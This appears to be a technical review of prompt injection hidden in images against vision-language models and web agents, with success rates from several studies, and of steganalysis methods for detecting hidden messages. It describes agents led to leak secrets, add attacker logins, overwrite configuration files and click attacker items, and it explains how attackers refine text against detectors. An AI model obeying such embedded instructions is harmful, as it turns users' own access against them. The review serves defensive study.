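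Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, studied images whose hidden instructions do not depend on one particular shrinking method. They built the instructions into busy scenes such as foliage and woven cloth. An attack counted as successful if a model failed to report the instruction at 512 by 512 pixels but reported it after shrinking. On average across four commercial models, this happened for 58.75% of the images at 64 by 64 pixels, but for only 5.60% at 336 by 336. Zhao and colleagues describe the smallest size, about that of a thumbnail, as a stress test. They did the shrinking themselves, so their rates apply to a product only if it shrinks images that severely. Models also do not necessarily obey the instructions they read, and web agents shown these images took actions that served the attacker in only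 about 4% of cases.

The same study proposes a detector, ScaleGuard, which compares the text a model finds in the full-size picture with the text it finds in nine smaller versions, made at three sizes with three shrinking methods. If text appears consistently in the small versions but not in the large one, ScaleGuard rejects the picture. On 70 attack images, this cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. When Zhao and colleagues then gave the attacker access to the detector and one round of retraining, ScaleGuard still cut the rate from 42.5% to 15.0% on a separate set of 40 images.

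ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 harmless images in the main test, but a detector that wrongly rejects 4% of harmless images would get the same result about one time in seventeen. ScaleGuard also has to examine ten versions of each image. It looks only for text that appears when the image is shrunk, so it would miss text that is readable at every size and commands that don't use words.

### Screenshots of pages

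An agent that works from screenshots can turn web text back into pixels after a cleaner has checked the page's code. The browser draws the page from its own copy of the code, and the screenshot records the result. The screenshot won't contain text that exactly matches its background colour, but it will contain text in a slightly different colour, like the second T above, which a person can easily miss.

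*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025) reports such an attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI assistant. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. They placed faint instructions on a page, and when a user took a screenshot of it to ask Comet a question, the assistant followed the instructions. It could then use the browser's tools with the user's access to any signed-in account.

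Chaikin and Sahib suspected that Comet used OCR to extract the text, but could not confirm this because Comet's code is not public. If Comet used OCR, it had the hidden instruction as a string and could have filtered it or marked it as untrusted before passing it to the model. If the pixels went straight to a vision-language model, there was no extracted text to filter. Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October and published the details on 21 October. The timeline in its post lists no fix.

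### Why stripping metadata is not enough

Image files also carry metadata, which is information stored separately from the picture, such as the date, camera model, location and sometimes a caption. An attacker can put an instruction in a text field such as the caption, and it will reach the model if the agent's software copies that field into the prompt. Deleting the metadata stops this attack and also removes private details such as the location.

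A tool that only strips metadata leaves the pixels unchanged, so faint lettering, picture puzzles, adversarial perturbations and messages in the last bits of the pixel values all remain. Deleting every field may also cause a photograph to reach the model rotated, because many phones store photographs sideways and record the correct orientation in a metadata field. Some services remove metadata by decoding the image and saving it again in a compressed format. In that case the compression changes the pixels.

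## How often do instructions hidden in images work on current models?

How often an instruction hidden in an image works depends mostly on how the image carries it. On three leading commercial models from spring 2026, readable text that attackers had refined against the model produced the exact tool call they wanted in 47% to 85% of cases. Perturbations computed on other models almost always failed on the same three models. Perturbations work far better when attackers have the model's weights, often succeeding more than 90% of the time, though researchers have shown this mainly on small open models. There is only weak evidence that a model can follow a steganographic payload without a decoder.

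### Readable text

The best evidence on commercial models comes from Chen and colleagues. They paired each of 100 document images with an ordinary user question about its contents, and gave the model a tool to call only if the user's request required it. The attacker could only add one line of text to the image. An attack succeeded only if the model issued the exact tool call the attacker had chosen for that document. Describing the call or writing it as code did not count. Many earlier studies used an easier test, in which no real user request competed with the image or a single word from the model counted as success.

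In this attack, the image contains the output the attacker wants, not an argument for a goal. A second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, then improves the wording over repeated rounds. In each round it proposes 32 versions, the target model responds to all of them, and a judge model scores the responses. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 50 rounds, or 1,600 attempts per document.

They compared this method with an earlier one that writes the attacker's goal into the image in plain language, and with three perturbation attacks computed on other models. The table gives the share of the 100 tool-call cases in which each method succeeded.

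| Target model | Best perturbation attack | Goal in plain language | Refined text | Refined text, faded almost to the page colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 9% | 47% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 18% | 85% | 77% |

The refined text succeeded in 85% to 100% of cases on three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. All three commercial developers have since released newer models.

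The search stopped as soon as one image worked, so the 47% is the share of documents for which the attacker found a working image, not the chance that any given image works. Without the search, the first version of the text succeeded in 4% of cases on Claude Opus 4.7, 6% on GPT-5.5 and 32% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Claude Opus 4.7, the median successful search took 17 rounds, or more than 500 images. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the search usually succeeded in the first round.

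An attacker who plants an image on a web page can't run that search against the visitor's own agent and may not know what the visitor will ask. Chen and colleagues tested these two limits separately. When they moved the refined text to a different document with a different question, it succeeded in 30% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini. When they refined the images on Claude Opus 4.7 and tested them on the other two models, the rates were 20% on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini. An attacker facing both limits would presumably do worse, but one image on a busy page can reach many agents.

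The image's position in the prompt probably matters too. Chen and colleagues placed it in the user's turn, as if the user had uploaded it. A browsing agent usually receives screenshots as tool results, and developers train models to give these less authority than the user. Chen and colleagues expect the attack to be less effective there but did not test this. Their success rates apply most directly to a user who uploads a stranger's document and may overstate the risk to a browsing agent.

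A second test tried to extract information instead of triggering an action. The system prompt contained an invented person's private details, such as health conditions and financial events, and an instruction not to reveal them. Refined text extracted the chosen detail in 90% of cases on Claude Opus 4.7 and 99% on the other two commercial models. This is an easier target than an exact tool call, since the model only has to mention a fact. The details leak only if someone other than the user can see the answer, as when an assistant replies in a shared channel or writes to a public page.

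### An image that succeeds where text fails

Chen and colleagues also attacked a simulation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, connected to a public channel on the chat service Discord. The attacker, an untrusted member of the channel, tried to make the agent overwrite one of its configuration files without posting anything that might alert the owner. OpenClaw wraps messages from untrusted members in warnings, and its system prompt forbids the model to follow instructions in outside content.

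Chen and colleagues tested whether an attacker could plant a sentence in the files an agent loads into its system prompt each time it starts. A sentence planted there becomes a standing instruction that appears to come from a trusted source. A text message combined with a refined image succeeded in 90% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Text alone, even when refined by the same kind of search, never succeeded on GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers then sent one image and one message to a real OpenClaw agent, which downloaded and ran a malicious script.

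All 100 cases in this test used the same file-writing tool, which makes them more alike than the document cases. That may be one reason GPT-5.5 did much worse here than in the document test. This similarity does not affect the comparison between text and image, because both attacks had the same goals. The comparison reveals a problem for an agent whose only filter reads text, because the filter could stop every message that works on its own and still let through half of a combined attack.

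### Faint text

The last column of the table gives results for attacks that tried to hide the text from people. As the text faded towards the page colour, the attack succeeded less often on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. At a middle setting it succeeded in 26% of cases on Claude and 30% on GPT-5.5, and when the text was close to the page colour it failed every time on both. Fading the text hardly reduced the success rate on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Very small text followed the same pattern, succeeding in 7% of cases on Claude, 5% on GPT-5.5 and 76% on Gemini.

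The test measured only whether the model made the tool call, so it does not show whether Claude and GPT-5.5 failed to read the faint text or read it and ignored it. The difference matters to defenders because a model that cannot read the text may become vulnerable when its developer improves its vision. Developers have reason to make that improvement, since a model that can read faint print is useful to people who work with poor scans.

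On the two more resistant models, an attacker must choose between an image that works and one that a person would overlook. If nobody is watching the agent, the attacker can use plain black text.

### Demonstrations on coding assistants

In July 2026 two groups publicised attacks on coding assistants, which routinely open files written by strangers. Both groups used lettering that the model reads directly, not a steganographic payload.

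NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the University of Missouri-Kansas City disclosed an attack called Ghostcommit on 11 July. The attack places an instruction in an image among a project's files and presents it as one of the project's conventions. An assistant that follows the instruction copies the contents of the `.env` file, where developers commonly keep passwords and access keys, into the source code. This exposes them to anyone who can read the code.

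The same model behaved differently in different products. According to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet followed the image's instructions when it ran inside the coding tools Cursor and Antigravity. Inside Anthropic's Claude Code, it read the same convention and refused, saying it would be inappropriate to leak secrets. Claude Code refused with every model the researchers tried. Malwarebytes attributes this to the software around the model, which determines what files to load, which conventions to trust and what safeguards to apply. A success rate measured on a bare model, like those in the table above, may therefore be much higher or lower than the rate for a product built on it.

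The second demonstration, InkJect, came from the security company DeepKeep. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes images that carried nearly invisible text, such as white on white, or text skewed so that OCR scanners misread it. In one test, a developer asked an assistant for a simple information page. After reading an image in a public code repository, the assistant also added a login system that gave the attacker administrator access.

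DeepKeep names GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as susceptible and says that success varied between them, but Davison gives no rates. InkJect does not contradict the lack of successes that Chen and colleagues found for faint text on newer models from the same two companies, because a demonstration needs only one success. The task was also easier for the attacker, since an assistant already writing code for a website only has to write more of it, and the attacker does not need an exactly correct tool call. Because DeepKeep sells protection against such attacks, there is reason to want figures before treating InkJect as common.

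### Perturbations computed on other models

Because the weights of commercial models are secret, attackers usually compute perturbations on open models and hope they also work on the commercial ones. Chen and colleagues tried three versions of this. Two never succeeded on any of the six models, in either the tool-call test or the private-details test. The third, CoTTA, which makes changes too small to notice, reached a success rate of 10% for tool calls on Gemini 3.1 Pro and at most 1% for private details.

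The two attacks that never succeeded had no limit on how much they could change the pixels, so overly small changes don't explain their failure. Chen and colleagues built one of these attacks themselves, using recent open models and full-resolution images to rule out the weaknesses of older methods. Zero successes in 100 cases is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, which could matter to an attacker who can show an image to thousands of agents.

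Chen and colleagues suggest that the size of the target is to blame. Perturbations do carry over between image classifiers, but a classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. A language model with a vocabulary of N tokens can produce N^L different outputs of length L. With 100,000 tokens and a tool call 30 tokens long, that is

100,000^30 = 10^150

possible outputs, of which the attacker needs exactly one. A small difference in how two models split text into tokens or format a conversation can be enough to spoil it.

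### Attackers who hold the weights

Matters are very different when the agent runs on an open model, because the attacker can compute the perturbation on the target itself.

*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who controls only an advertisement or product picture on an otherwise legitimate page. The picture covered about 300 by 300 pixels, roughly a tenth of a 1280 by 720 screenshot. The tests ran four open models on 163 tasks from real websites, using an agent framework called SeeAct, in which the model first describes its next action in words and then matches that description to a button or link on the page. The attack changed the description in 95.0% to 98.3% of cases and carried through both stages in 70.2% to 97.2%. Against a browser agent running in OpenClaw with one of the same models, it succeeded in 98.5% of cases.

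Plain text written in the same space got through both stages in only 3.7% to 27.0% of cases. This reverses the result on commercial models, where text worked but perturbations did not. However, the text in this test followed fixed templates, and a search like Chen and colleagues' would probably have improved it.

Dai and colleagues also showed 30 people pairs of screenshots, one with their attack and one with a rival attack, and asked them to pick the one that looked malicious. Participants picked the researchers' own attack in 22 of 300 comparisons. Several of the rivals showed pop-ups or blocks of text, so the result establishes that the perturbed picture is less conspicuous than those, but not that people would take it for an unaltered advertisement.

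Their attack assumes that the attacker knows the page and the user's request, because it computes each picture for a particular screenshot and task. Computing a picture took about an hour on average. But real pages vary, and a shop may list the same product first for one visitor and fifth for another, beside different competitors. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* that layout changes cut the success rate of a simpler, older method, which computes its perturbation on a single screenshot, to between 0% and 5.5%.

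WebMirage, a method from Han and colleagues, computes a single image perturbation designed to work across many rearrangements of the page and many possible requests. The attacker controls one picture, such as a product thumbnail or a tutor's profile photograph, and wants the agent to choose that item. Han and colleagues tested the method on 2,250 tasks in which the agent chose something else without the attack. Averaged over four agent configurations, WebMirage made the agent click on the attacker's item in 91.9% of cases, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier method. New layouts lowered the success rate by between 1.6 and 8.1 percentage points, and rewording the user's request lowered it from 94.1% to 89.8%.

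In the runs with SeeAct, the agent made the wrong click 90.0% of the time and went on to complete the purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9% of runs. Page errors, pop-ups and login screens accounted for most of the difference. It was rare for an agent to notice the mistake and go back.

The attack's success depends on the size of the picture and how much its colours can be changed. On home-services sites, which use smaller pictures, success fell to between 69% and 80%, although Han and colleagues note that requests on those sites also rely more on written details such as experience. They normally let each colour value change by up to 16 steps on a 0 to 255 scale. Halving that limit reduced success on a set of shopping tasks from 93.8% to 73.2%.

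Nearly all of this advantage disappears on unrelated models. Perturbations computed on one model succeeded 81.2% to 93.5% of the time on a close relative, such as the next version or a retrained variant, but only 4.5% to 23.8% of the time on models with a different architecture. They still made the attacker's click more likely on the unrelated models, but usually not by enough for the attack to succeed.

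The high success rates on related models seem to conflict with the results of Chen and colleagues, who had no success with perturbations even though two of their targets, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B, came from the same families as smaller models used to compute the attack. Two differences between the tests could explain this. First, the related models in WebMirage largely share the network that turns pixels into vectors. Second, the WebMirage attacker needed only a click on one of a handful of labelled items, which also fits the user's task, since a user who wants to buy a lamp still gets a lamp. The attacks that Chen and colleagues tested had to make the model do something unrelated to the request and spell it out exactly.

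A company that builds an agent on a public model, or on a lightly retrained version of one, should therefore assume that attackers can compute working perturbations for it. Keeping the retrained weights secret may not help much. Present evidence suggests the danger is smaller for closed models, which Dai and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. Neither study tested a large, recent open model. Most of WebMirage's targets had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and one of them, LLaVA-1.5, dates from 2023.

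### Steganographic payloads without a decoder

*Invisible Injections* (Pathade, 2025) is the study most often cited for prompt injection by steganography. It claims that vision-language models can extract and obey a hidden message during ordinary image processing, without an extraction tool. If that were true, steganographic payloads would threaten every agent that processes images.

Pathade hid instructions in images and reported success rates of 18.9% when hiding them in the last bits of pixel values, 22.7% in the frequency components that JPEG compression uses, and 31.8% with a neural network trained to hide data. Combining all three methods gave 24.3%. The eight target models included GPT-4V, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Pro Vision, with success rates of 14.8% to 18.3%, and older open models, with rates of up to 36.8%. Even if these figures are right, they are for models several generations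 old.

The paper hypothesises that the model decodes the hidden message, but never tests this in isolation. The hypothesis is hard to believe for the last-bit method, which scatters the message over pixels in an order that depends on a secret key the model does not have. As the paper writes the formula, the combined method can also lose the hidden bits to rounding. Its final image is a weighted average of three versions of the picture, and the last-bit version has less than half the weight. If hiding a bit changes a value from 100 to 101 in that version and the other two leave it at 100, the average is below 100.5 and rounds back to 100.

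The neural method may instead work without the model decoding a hidden instruction. Pathade says that training the method against features of the target models exploited weaknesses specific to each, which is close to computing an adversarial perturbation. That would require access to the models' internals, but the paper describes an attacker without that access.

Several of the results are odd in themselves:

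- Visible text written on the image succeeded in only 8.2% of cases, less than any of the three hiding methods. A model would have to follow an invisible message more readily than one it can plainly read.
- The paper credits the combined method with a benefit from joining the three techniques, yet it did worse than the neural method alone.
- The abstract mentions 12 datasets and the description of the method lists six.
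- In a test of whether people could tell altered images from originals, they were right 54.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 51.4% to 57.0%. That interval excludes 50%, but the paper reports no significant difference from guessing.

Pathade also cites an earlier study in which visual prompt injection redirected GPT-4V in 15.8% of attempts, close to the 16.2% reported for hidden payloads on the same model. Because the two kinds of attack differ, the similar rates do not show whether the model decoded the hidden payloads. The closest thing to a control is a set of harmless hidden prompts, which produced false positives in 2.1% of cases. This suggests that the scoring did not count every odd answer as a success, but it does not show what caused the answers it did count.

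A better control would hide the same instruction in two copies of a picture, once normally and once with its bits scrambled, changing the picture by the same amount each time. If the model decodes the message, only the unscrambled version should work. If both work equally well, the model is reacting to the change in the picture. Chen and colleagues did not test steganographic payloads, so their results do not show whether models decode them. Pathade's 24.3% is not a sound estimate of how often an agent without such a tool would obey a hidden message.

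## How does steganalysis find a hidden message?

A defender who has the original picture can compare it with the received file to find hidden data. An agent's operator can do this with pictures it already holds, such as its company's logo. The operator doesn't have the original of a stranger's photograph, so steganalysis relies on regularities that most photographs share, such as the way neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Changes too small to see can still disturb these regularities enough to measure.

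*Deep Learning for Image Steganography and Steganalysis* (Yousfi, 2022) describes the task as a choice between two hypotheses: the image comes from the population of clean images, or from the population of stego images, which contain hidden messages. A defender who knew both populations exactly could calculate how probable the image is under each and compare the results. Real photographs are too varied for that, so early detectors tested for one known side effect of one hiding method. Later detectors learn the difference between clean and stego images from examples.

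### Counting pairs of pixel values

Overwriting the last bit of a pixel value can turn 100 into 101 or 101 into 100, but never 101 into 102. The values therefore form fixed pairs: 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on up to 254 and 255. In a clean picture, one value in a pair is usually more common than the other. An encrypted message looks like random bits, so if it overwrites the last bit of every pixel, each pixel is equally likely to end up with either value in its pair, and the two counts become nearly equal.

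The chi-square test measures how unequal they are. If the two values of a pair occur a and b times, with an average of m = (a + b) / 2, the pair contributes

(a − m)² / m.

Suppose that the value 100 occurs 300 times in a clean picture and 101 occurs 100 times, so that m is 200.

| Share of pixels carrying data | Count of 100 | Count of 101 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 100 | (300 − 200)² / 200 = 50 |
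| All | about 200 | about 200 | about 0 |
| 5% | about 295 | about 105 | (295 − 200)² / 200 ≈ 45.1 |

The test adds up the contributions of all the pairs, and a total close to zero suggests hidden data.

In the 5% case, 15 of the 300 pixels with value 100 carry data, and about half of those change to 101. About 2.5 pixels change the other way, so the counts become about 295 and 105, and the pair's contribution falls from 50 to 45.1. Many clean pictures contain pairs with similar counts, so 45.1 would look low only to someone who knew the original figure. If a share f of the pixels carries data, the contribution is multiplied by (1 − f)². The 500-character message described earlier, which occupied 0.13% of the values in a 1024 by 1024 picture, would lower it from 50 to 49.9.

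A message written continuously from the top of the picture is easier to find, because the defender can test that region alone. Scattering the message across the picture prevents this, so researchers developed tests that compare neighbouring pixels. *StegExpose* (2014) presents a tool for detecting last-bit hiding and covers several of these tests. One of them, RS analysis, takes small groups of neighbouring pixels and swaps their values either within the usual pairs, such as 100 and 101, or within shifted pairs, such as 101 and 102. In a clean picture, both kinds of swap make the groups rougher about equally often. Overwriting last bits upsets this balance, because it moves values only within the usual pairs.

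Westfeld reported an improved chi-square test in *Detecting Low Embedding Rates*. It detects about 0.2 hidden bits per pixel in colour images. In a 1024 by 1024 picture, that is about 26,000 characters, roughly fifty times the length of the 500-character message.

In response, some hiding methods add or subtract one at random instead of overwriting the last bit, so 101 can also become 102 and the fixed pairs disappear. Yousfi describes this variant as generally more secure than overwriting but still very detectable by other means. *Exploiting Preserved Statistics for Steganalysis* (2004) examined a method that restricted its last-bit changes to pass tests on pixel counts. The restriction made it easier to detect with a different statistic.

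### Noise residuals and rich models

Most of the variation in a photograph comes from the scene, and hidden data adds only a weak signal. Detectors therefore begin by removing as much of the scene as they can. This is one of the filters that Yousfi lists, next to a smooth patch of a picture:

```
Filter              Patch
-1   2  -1          100 102 104
 2  -4   2          101 103 105
-1   2  -1          102 104 106
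```

The detector multiplies each pixel value by the number in the same position in the filter and adds the results. The four corners contribute −412, the four edges 824 and the centre −412, for a total of 0. If hidden data lowers the central value from 103 to 102, the total becomes 4. The filter removes the brightness of the patch and turns a change of one step into a difference of four.

The total is a noise residual, the difference between a pixel's value and the value predicted from its neighbours. This kind of filter, called a high-pass filter, keeps abrupt differences between neighbours and removes gradual ones. Cameras also add noise, so a residual of 4 at one pixel does not prove that the picture hides a message. Steganalysis instead looks for evidence in the pattern of residuals across the whole picture.

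A camera's processing leaves relationships between the noise in neighbouring pixels, and random changes weaken them. *Rich Models for Steganalysis of Digital Images* (Fridrich and Kodovský, 2012) describes a way to measure these relationships in detail. The method applies many high-pass filters, rounds the residuals to a few levels and counts how often each combination of neighbouring residuals occurs. With five levels, a row of four neighbours has 5⁴ = 625 possible combinations. The full set of counts, the Spatial Rich Model (SRM), contains 34,671 features from 106 smaller models, according to DDE Lab's *Feature Extractors for Steganalysis* (2011).

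Nobody could set rules for so many features by hand, so the defender trains a classifier on clean pictures and copies of them with hidden messages. One common classifier, the support vector machine, finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. Another takes a majority vote among many simple classifiers.

Detectors that learned from residuals outperformed the specialised tests even on last-bit overwriting, the method those tests were designed to detect. In *Steganalysis of LSB Replacement Using Parity-Aware Features*, Fridrich and Kodovský attribute the improvement to the use of relationships between neighbouring residuals. One of the most accurate earlier tests had treated residuals as independent of one another.

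Published results usually assume a well-informed defender. Yousfi follows the convention that the defender knows the hiding method, the source of the clean pictures and the length of the message, and lacks only the secret key, the message and the original picture. This is a demanding test for a hiding method, but the results overstate how well a detector would work on unfamiliar pictures from the web.

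### Neural networks

In a rich model, people design the features and only the classifier learns from examples. A convolutional neural network learns the features and the classifier together. It slides small grids of weights over the picture, much like the filter above, and passes the results through many layers. Training adjusts the weights to reduce classification errors. Chaumont (2019), in *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018*, reports that the first of these networks approached the accuracy of rich models in 2015 and that several had clearly overtaken them by 2018.

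Ordinary image classifiers are poorly suited to steganalysis because they learn to ignore slight noise, which is where steganalysis looks for evidence of a hidden message. Most early steganalysis networks therefore began with high-pass filters. XuNet used a single fixed filter, and Yedroudj-Net later used 30 filters taken from the rich model. Chaumont explains that the filters speed up training and are probably necessary when the training set is small, such as 4,000 pairs of clean and stego images.

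SRNet learns its own filters instead of using fixed ones, and Chaumont says it needs more than 15,000 pairs to do so. *Deep residual network for steganalysis of digital images* (2019), which introduced SRNet, describes an enlarged front part that computes noise residuals without pooling. Pooling merges neighbouring values into one, which shrinks the data but can average away changes of a single step. SRNet first shrinks the picture in the eighth of its 12 blocks. Yousfi displayed the output of an early layer and found that it resembled noise residuals and edge outlines, so training had produced something similar to the hand-designed filters.

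*A Siamese CNN for Image Steganalysis* (You, Zhang and Zhao, 2021) introduces SiaStegNet, a network that compares regions of the same picture to detect hidden data. The noise in different regions of a clean photograph tends to be related, and hidden data can disturb that relationship. Two identical branches process different regions, and the network then combines their outputs. The design is also meant to handle pictures of any size.

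Yousfi investigated why neural networks outperform rich models and found that the networks can use strong traces confined to a small area. A rich model adds up its counts over the whole picture, which dilutes such traces. However, Yousfi also describes some hiding methods for JPEG files on which standard networks did worse than rich models.

Later results weakened the case for specially designed networks. In the public competition ALASKA II, networks trained first to recognise everyday objects and then on stego images significantly outperformed SRNet. Yousfi improved them further by removing the step that shrinks the picture in the first layer. A detector evidently does not need hand-made filters, but it still benefits from keeping the picture at full resolution for as long as possible.

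Most of the detectors that Sun and colleagues benchmarked took 1.3 to 1.5 milliseconds per image, so an operator could scan every picture an agent opens without noticeable delay. They also found that the strongest networks detected even the hiding methods that best preserved a picture's appearance, at least when the training and test images came from the same source.

### Detectors for one family of methods

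A defender who expects a particular hiding method can exploit its weakness. *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography* (Mallet and Bas, 2026) does this for neural networks that hide a whole picture inside another of the same size. An attacker could use such a network to deliver a picture of written instructions.

They first examined HiNet, one of the best-known of these networks, and found that its changes do not look like random noise. The changes carry visible traces of the hidden picture, mostly its coarse shapes. The stego image is therefore a mixture of two pictures, and statistical techniques for separating mixed signals, such as two voices in a recording, can partly pull them apart. The detector works in four steps:

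1. A wavelet transform splits each of the three colour channels into four bands, from coarse shapes to fine detail, giving 12 bands.
2. Principal component analysis recombines the bands and ranks the results by how much of the picture's variation they contain. The strongest components mainly contain the visible picture, so the detector keeps two of the weakest.
3. Independent component analysis turns these two into a pair of signals that are as statistically independent as possible.
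4. The detector describes each signal with four numbers: its average, its spread, how lopsided it is and how often it takes extreme values. A support vector machine classifies the picture from the resulting eight numbers.

Mallet and Bas tested this detector on five hiding methods. For each method, they used 2,500 stego images and an equal number of clean ones, so guessing would be right half the time. They also tested SRM with a support vector machine.

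| Hiding method | Accuracy with eight features | Accuracy with SRM |
|---|---|---|
| HiNet | 80.31% | 99.02% |
| PRIS | 84.62% | 99.96% |
| DeepMIH | 82.58% | 99.92% |
| Baluja | 61.83% | 80.06% |
| Weng | 74.96% | 99.64% |

The eight features did worst on the Baluja and Weng methods. Mallet and Bas explain that these methods alter pixels directly, while the other three work on wavelet bands like those the detector uses. Mallet and Bas chose which two components to keep by trying every pair on HiNet images, which may slightly inflate the HiNet result.

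The general-purpose rich model was more accurate on all five methods. The eight features are mainly useful for showing why these methods are detectable. The 99% figures may also depend on the test conditions. A rich-model detector scored below 0.6 on DeepMIH in the benchmark by Sun and colleagues, which used other pictures and a different classifier.

Most of these hiding networks, including HiNet, use no secret key, so a defender who suspects HiNet can run its extraction network on the picture. That would reveal the hidden picture itself, not just the likelihood that one exists.

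High accuracy on these methods is not good evidence that a detector can find short messages. Hiding a whole picture requires extensive changes, but an attacker can hide a sentence or two while leaving nearly all of the pixels unchanged.

### Changes hidden in texture

An attacker can also choose where to make the changes. Content-adaptive hiding methods assign each pixel a penalty for being changed, which is high in smooth areas such as a clear sky and low in textured areas such as gravel or foliage. They then place the message so that the total penalty is as low as possible. The penalty can be so high in very smooth areas that the method makes no changes there.

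This works because texture is hard to predict. In the smooth patch above, a change of one step moved the residual from 0 to 4. In a patch of gravel, clean residuals might range from −100 to 100, so a shift of 4 barely changes their distribution. The same number of changes therefore leaves weaker evidence in textured areas than when spread evenly over the picture.

Detectors perform poorly on short messages. Omego and Bosy (2025), in *Cover-Parameterised Multichannel Hybrid Steganography*, tested a rich-model detector and two neural networks on content-adaptive hiding. They measured how often a detector gives a random stego image a higher score than a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance. This rate was 0.50 to 0.54 at 0.1 hidden bits per pixel and 0.54 to 0.57 at 0.2, and it rose substantially at 0.4. Omego and Bosy designed the hiding scheme, so they had less reason than a defender to make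 the detectors as accurate as possible.

Even the lowest of these rates allows a long message. A 512 by 512 greyscale picture has 262,144 pixels, so 0.1 bits per pixel is enough for about 3,300 characters. A prompt injection can fit in 500 characters, which need only 0.015 bits per pixel. This makes it harder to detect than the messages in most published tests.

However, the attacker needs a hiding method that the agent can decode. If the agent's extraction tool reads only plain last bits, a message hidden by a more sophisticated method will never reach the model. Plain last-bit hiding is common, used by 1,024 of the 2,863 image-hiding tools in a survey Yousfi cites. An operator who knows which methods the agent's tools can decode can train a detector on those first.

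If the defender knows the rule an adaptive method uses to choose pixels, a detector can also estimate where changes are most likely and give those areas more weight. maxSRM, a version of the rich model, does this, and SRNet also improved when given a map of likely changes. The estimates are imperfect because the defender must calculate them from a picture that the hidden message may already have altered.

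Steganalysis can also use colour. *Rich model for Steganalysis of color images* adds features that compare residuals across the three colour channels. Adaptive hiding methods tend to change the same pixels in every channel, and the new features seemed to make these methods easier to detect, more so than other hiding methods.

### What an operator receives

A detector returns a score and does not recover the message. A neural network usually produces two numbers, a for "stego" and b for "clean", and converts them into a value between 0 and 1:

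p = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

If a is 2 and b is 0, p is about 0.88. Researchers usually call p a probability, although Chaumont notes that the name is imprecise. Its value also reflects the mix of images used in training, which is normally half stego. Where hidden data is rare, even an image that scores 0.99 is probably clean, for the same reason that most flags were false in the earlier example of a million images.

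The operator also has to choose a threshold, the score at which the software flags a picture. In Yousfi's example, a detector that flags 5% of clean pictures misses 36% of stego pictures. Raising the threshold until the detector misses half of the stego pictures reduces false alarms to 1.8% of clean pictures. An agent that opens 1,000 clean pictures a day would get 50 false alarms at the lower threshold or 18 at the higher one.

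Stopping the agent's task for every alarm would be impractical at such rates, so a flag is more useful for triggering a precaution that allows the task to continue. The most suitable precaution is to let the model view the picture but keep the file away from extraction tools and code runners. The payload normally has no effect without a decoder, and a false alarm rarely disrupts the task because few tasks require an agent to extract data from a photograph. The operator could also give the agent an altered copy of the picture, or send the file to a person for review if the task justifies the delay.

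Some detectors, such as those in *Quantitative steganalysis using rich models*, estimate how much hidden data a picture contains. These estimates can help the operator decide which files to examine first, though a file hiding only a short instruction would rank low. To read the message, the operator would need the right extraction method and, in many cases, the key. Common extraction programs may reveal the message in a flagged file, but if they find nothing, the file could still contain one.

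## Why do steganalysis detectors fail outside the conditions they were trained for?

A steganalysis detector is trained on clean images from certain sources and on copies of them in which certain methods have hidden data, and it learns to tell the two sets apart. Images from another camera or website can differ from both sets, and another hiding method leaves different traces. Either change can make a nearly perfect detector useless. An agent that browses the web faces both changes at once, because strangers choose the images and the hiding method.

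### Scores on familiar images

The benchmark by Sun and colleagues tests eight detectors against 12 hiding methods, seven that hide a picture and five that hide text. The clean images come from DIV2K, a set of high-quality photographs, and a larger set of 7,200 photographs from the ALASKA II competition. Earlier benchmarks mostly hid random bits, but Sun and colleagues hid hateful memes and harmful instructions, which let them check whether the content was still usable after extraction.

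The first tests used the same hiding method and image collection that each detector had trained on. Two neural networks, StegNet and SiaStegNet, did best, with average F1-scores of about 0.99 or higher on hidden pictures and about 0.97 on hidden text. The rich-model detector averaged 0.68 to 0.80 on hidden pictures and below 0.60 on hidden text. Half of the test images contained hidden data, so a program that flagged every image would score 0.67.

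SRNet was less consistent. On the ALASKA II photographs, it scored 0.98 or higher on three of the picture-hiding methods but only 0.45 on DeepMIH and 0.46 on StegFormer, the two methods that change a picture least.

The averages for text include HiDDeN and RoSteALS, which would be of little use to an attacker because they never returned a message intact and got about 70% or more of the characters wrong. They were also among the easiest to detect. SteganoGAN returned about three-quarters of its messages intact, and the two best detectors scored only 0.88 to 0.90 against it. CLPSTNet returned 92% to 98% intact, but both detectors scored about 0.98 against it.

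All 12 methods rely on neural networks, and an agent could read the hidden messages only if it had the matching extraction network. The benchmark does not include plain last-bit hiding, which common extraction tools can read.

Each detector took between 0.2 and 0.5 hours to train on a single graphics processor, while most of the picture-hiding networks took 13.5 to 57 hours and DeepMIH took 153. The defender's time advantage is much smaller for hidden text, since CLPSTNet trained in 0.7 hours. An attacker can also avoid training a hiding network by downloading one that someone else has trained.

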